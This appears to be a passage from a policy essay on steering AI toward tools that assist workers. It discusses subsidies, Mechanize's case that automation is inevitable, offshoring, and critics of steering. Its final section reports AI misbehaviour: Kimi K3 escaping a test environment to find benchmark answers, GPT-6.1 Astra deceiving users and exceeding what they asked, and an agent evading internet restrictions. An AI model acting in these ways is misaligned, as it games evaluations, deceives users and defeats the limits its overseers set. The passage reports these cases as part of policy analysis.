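Training goals, and to some extent uncertainty reports, depend on whoever trains the model. Smaller companies and employers can change the rest, so a government could influence those parts even if frontier developers ignored it.

These parts become less valuable to the technician as the model improves. If the technician no longer adds anything to the diagnosis, a good interface may help them keep control, but it won't make their expertise worth paying for. The employer can also undo the design. An airline could buy the Assistant and a year later let it approve repairs, unless a contract or safety rule prevented this.

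### Developers who expect to automate everything

A subsidy changes a developer's plans only if it is large compared with what the developer expects to earn from something else. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a developer can spend $1 billion either on assistants that will bring in $1.5 billion or on a project to automate most office work, which will bring in $50 billion if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If the developer thinks the project has a 3 per cent chance of success, the two choices are equally attractive.

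A 20 per cent subsidy for assistants, worth $200 million, would lead developers who put the project's chance of success between 3 and 3.4 per cent to switch to assistants. Those who put it lower would have built assistants anyway. A developer who puts it at 10 per cent expects $5 billion from the project and would need a subsidy of more than $3.5 billion to choose assistants.

Some people in the industry consider full automation close to certain. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) describes the angry reaction to the launch of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. Its co-founder Tamay Besiroglu told the New York Times that the company wanted a fully automated economy "as fast as possible", a remark quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job ‘as Fast as Possible’*.

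Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) give the company's reasons in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that inventions depend on earlier inventions, and that once those exist, somebody soon takes the next step. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Societies that had no contact, such as Spain and the Aztec empire, also developed many of the same technologies. They conclude that people can affect when a technology arrives and who builds it, but have little influence over what gets invented.

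Barnett and colleagues also argue that societies reject a technology only when they lose little by doing so. The United States could nearly give up nuclear power because coal, oil and gas do the same job about as well. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, so many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. They think AI that replaces workers is more like nuclear weapons. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room to clean it, whereas a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. A country that limited itself to AI that assists workers would therefore fall behind.

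Simultaneous discovery is weaker evidence than it seems that inventors would make the same things under different incentives. Hall and Héroult independently invented the same process for making aluminium, but they had similar reasons to want to make it cheaply. Historians also can't count the inventions that nobody tried to make. Patent studies that compare inventors with different incentives find that they invented different things, and American research contracts in the Second World War seem to have permanently changed the direction of the country's invention.

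The argument about substitutes may support steering. If a society can easily restrict a technology when a substitute is about as good and nearly as cheap, it should be able to restrict AI that works alone wherever a person with an AI assistant does almost as well at a similar cost. That condition may continue to hold for aircraft repair for some time, but it probably no longer holds for translating routine letters. Whether automation is inevitable would then depend on how far AI alone outperforms people with AI, which varies by task.

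Governments can also encourage companies to develop the substitute. When governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, there were no good replacements on the market for many uses. Manufacturers developed replacements once they knew the old market would shrink.

Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but reply that it has been feasible for only about a generation and would take decades to give anyone an advantage. Nuclear weapons give an immediate advantage, yet they have spread less than people once feared. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, and there are nine today. This history shows that a powerful military incentive is not always decisive, but it doesn't show that similar restrictions would work for AI, because people can copy AI models,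 which makes them harder to contain.

In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, Drago (2025) argues that society can still speed up some technologies relative to others. Barnett and colleagues themselves accept that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. A policy to support human judgment would mostly try to do these things. A 15-year delay would matter to a mechanic because it is a large part of a career, even though it hardly matters in the history of civilisation.

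Even if Mechanize is wrong, developers who agree with it will respond less to subsidies. Acemoglu and colleagues blame part of the problem on the industry's ideology, but say that as economists they can offer little advice on how to change it. Not everyone in the industry agrees with Mechanize. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced a team to build highly capable systems that serve people rather than replace them, according to Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft*. Companies that build products on other firms' models tend to need paying customers soon, so current prices and subsidies should matter more to them than to a developer betting on full automation.

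### When development moves elsewhere

A government that makes AI development more expensive may only drive it abroad. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs to Europe and the United States, where new industries used them. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted a chip that would give the government access to encrypted messages. Barnett and colleagues cite both cases and say the American effort collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet.

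AI models can spread just as easily. Some developers publish a model's weights, the files others need to run and modify it. The developer can then do less to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards, as Baptista (2026) explains in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. Britain's AI Security Institute has estimated that these open models trail the leading closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. An employer could therefore avoid a tax on closed models by using an open model that is roughly half a year behind.

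Policies that apply to the users or buyers of AI are harder to avoid, because a hospital and its patients cannot move as easily as a data centre.

| Policy | Does it still apply if the developer moves abroad? | Does it still apply if the employer runs an open model itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on training AI models | No | No |
| Tax on sales of AI services | Yes, if it covers foreign sellers | No |
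| Design rules for AI products | Yes, if they cover imports | Only if they also cover systems that employers build |
| Employer's liability for harm | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions on public purchasing | Yes | Yes |
| Lower payroll taxes | Yes | Yes |

Open models could also help people keep control. Researchers can modify them to test better ways of reporting uncertainty, and a hospital that runs its own copy doesn't have to accept an update that makes the software harder to supervise.

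Some work can move abroad too. American airlines already send planes abroad for major maintenance, so a rule that applied only to hangars in the United States might move more repairs overseas. A rule covering all repairs to American-registered planes would be harder to avoid, and American regulators already certify foreign repair stations. But regulators would find it much harder to tell whether someone abroad had used AI alone to write a legal memo.

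In a small market, rules on how AI is used may change how people work without changing what companies invent. If a country provides 1 per cent of a developer's revenue and requires radiologists to stay in charge, the developer may add a confirmation button for that country, or stop selling there, rather than redesign the product.

### What officials don't know

*AI: To Steer or Not To Steer*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a Washington think tank, argues that officials know too little to steer AI well. It opens with Theodore Maiman, who built the first laser and was still calling it "a solution seeking a problem" in 1964. To discourage so-so automation, officials would have to predict whether workers will use a tool as an aid or give it the whole task, and how much it will raise productivity. They would also need to know whether jobs lost at one company will reappear at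 its suppliers or customers, and which future inventions might depend on the tool.

EIG's main example is the telephone operator. Operating a switchboard was among the most common jobs for American women when AT&T began replacing operators with mechanical switches. EIG cites the economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, who found that the operators often lost their jobs and were less likely to be working years later. Those who found other work tended to earn less. But younger women who entered the labour market later were not permanently worse off, because employers in other sectors hired them and wages did not fall much. The mechanical switches also led to the digital ones in modern telephone networks. EIG concludes that governments should help displaced workers and let the technology develop.

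The example is a good reason not to judge a technology only by its first effects on jobs. But other employers could hire the young women partly because the switches automated only telephone work, whereas a general-purpose model could affect many kinds of office work at once. Connecting calls also took skill but relatively little judgment, so society lost less by automating it than it might by automating medical or legal decisions.

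The usual reply to EIG is that governments already influence the direction of invention through taxes, grants and purchasing. EIG accepts this for grants but considers it a crucial difference that officials who review grant applications don't ask how a technology will affect demand for labour. But the effect exists even when officials ignore it. The 2025 tax law widened software's tax advantage over labour, whether or not anyone in Congress considered the effect on workers such as aircraft mechanics.

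Governments can't be neutral by doing nothing, but they might not steer well if they tried. How much they need to know depends on the policy. Reducing the gap between taxes on labour and software requires no predictions about particular tools, though the right size of the change is uncertain. Subsidising a list of approved assistants does require such predictions, which EIG thinks nobody can make. The hospitals in the radiology example had to decide which mistakes mattered most, but they could test finished products instead of predicting which design would work.

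EIG also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. It considers this more likely when a few large developers know much more than officials and the policy's goal is hard to define. Suppose a certificate for "human-centred design" costs $5 million in testing and legal work. A company whose software reads 10 million scans pays 50 cents a scan, while a newcomer with 200,000 pays $25. The large company might support the certificate even if it did nothing to help radiologists.

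Professions can also shape rules to serve their own interests. An association of radiologists might ask for two signatures on every scan, which would protect jobs whether or not it improved diagnosis. A public buyer can reduce both problems by paying for the tests itself and publishing the results. But it still needs experts to design the tests, and many of them will work for AI companies or belong to the profession.

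EIG prefers policies that would be useful whether or not AI greatly disrupts the labour market. Help for displaced workers fits that description, and so do public trials of whether AI tools improve people's decisions. For example, patients would benefit from the results of trials of medical AI tools even if no doctor lost a job.

### What developers have changed

In autumn 2026, two developers changed a model or its release for safety reasons, and another published a plan to do so. In October the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. To reduce the model's hacking skills, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and from the simulated environments where the model practises tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the released model solved 81 per cent of tasks on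 the company's own test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version without these cuts. The released model remained good at ordinary programming, scoring 65.7 per cent on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 per cent.

A developer can therefore weaken a particular skill, but the same results show how hard it is to separate related skills. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 per cent of the hacking tasks. The new model's score would have been about 57 percentage points higher without the cuts and was still about 48 points higher with them, so the cuts prevented only about a sixth of the improvement. Exploiting software has a lot in common with writing it. Diagnosing patients without a doctor probably has even more in common with helping a doctor diagnose them, so it could be even harder to remove the first ability while keeping the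 second.

Moonshot said it did not want its open models to extend the frontier of hacking ability. It was also under pressure, because Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment in August to find a benchmark's answers online. Baptista notes that China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools a week before the new release. The proposal probably came too late to cause the cuts, which Moonshot had to make during training, but the company may have expected new rules.

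In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026), the company's tests had found high levels of deception, and the model sometimes did more than users had asked without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised limits and preventing it from being too "lazy" to finish a task when it meets an obstacle. 凤凰网's *OpenAI因安全担忧取消发布GPT-6.1 Astra新模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Wall Street Journal's report, says that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but performed worse on honesty and staying within limits.

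The case suggests that developers can influence how readily a model asks a person for direction, and that they may give up a release when the model asks too rarely. OpenAI acted on its own test results, after a summer of reports about AI systems behaving in unintended ways. The week before, it said it had paused training of its most capable models because an agent had got around restrictions on internet access. The setback to its releases was short, since Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

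Microsoft also published a draft code of conduct in September, but THE Journal reported that the company had not yet used it in training. Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that Microsoft wants the code to guide its models from 2027. The code would require the models never to resist correction or shutdown, and to communicate in ways people can understand, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). THE Journal reported that the code also ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Microsoft spent five or six months on the draft as concern about controlling powerful AI grew across the industry. The draft, quoted in MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026), predicts that AI will surpass people at most tasks within a decade and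 calls controlling it one of humanity's greatest challenges.

None of these examples measures how developers respond to a tax or subsidy. The companies were worried about models that could help hackers, deceive users or resist correction, and such models could also drive away customers or lead to stricter laws. Their response resembles the one to the radiation scandal, when fear of harm led companies to invent safer scanners. It gives little indication of how developers would respond to a grant for assistants or a slightly lower payroll tax.

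The changes also concern safety and control more than the value of human work. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) treats a model's ability to do expert-level work on its own as a separate risk from its ability to undermine human control. A model could do a professional's whole job and still stop when told to. Honest reports and reliable stopping controls would make such a model easier to supervise, but they would also make employers more willing to let it work unsupervised.
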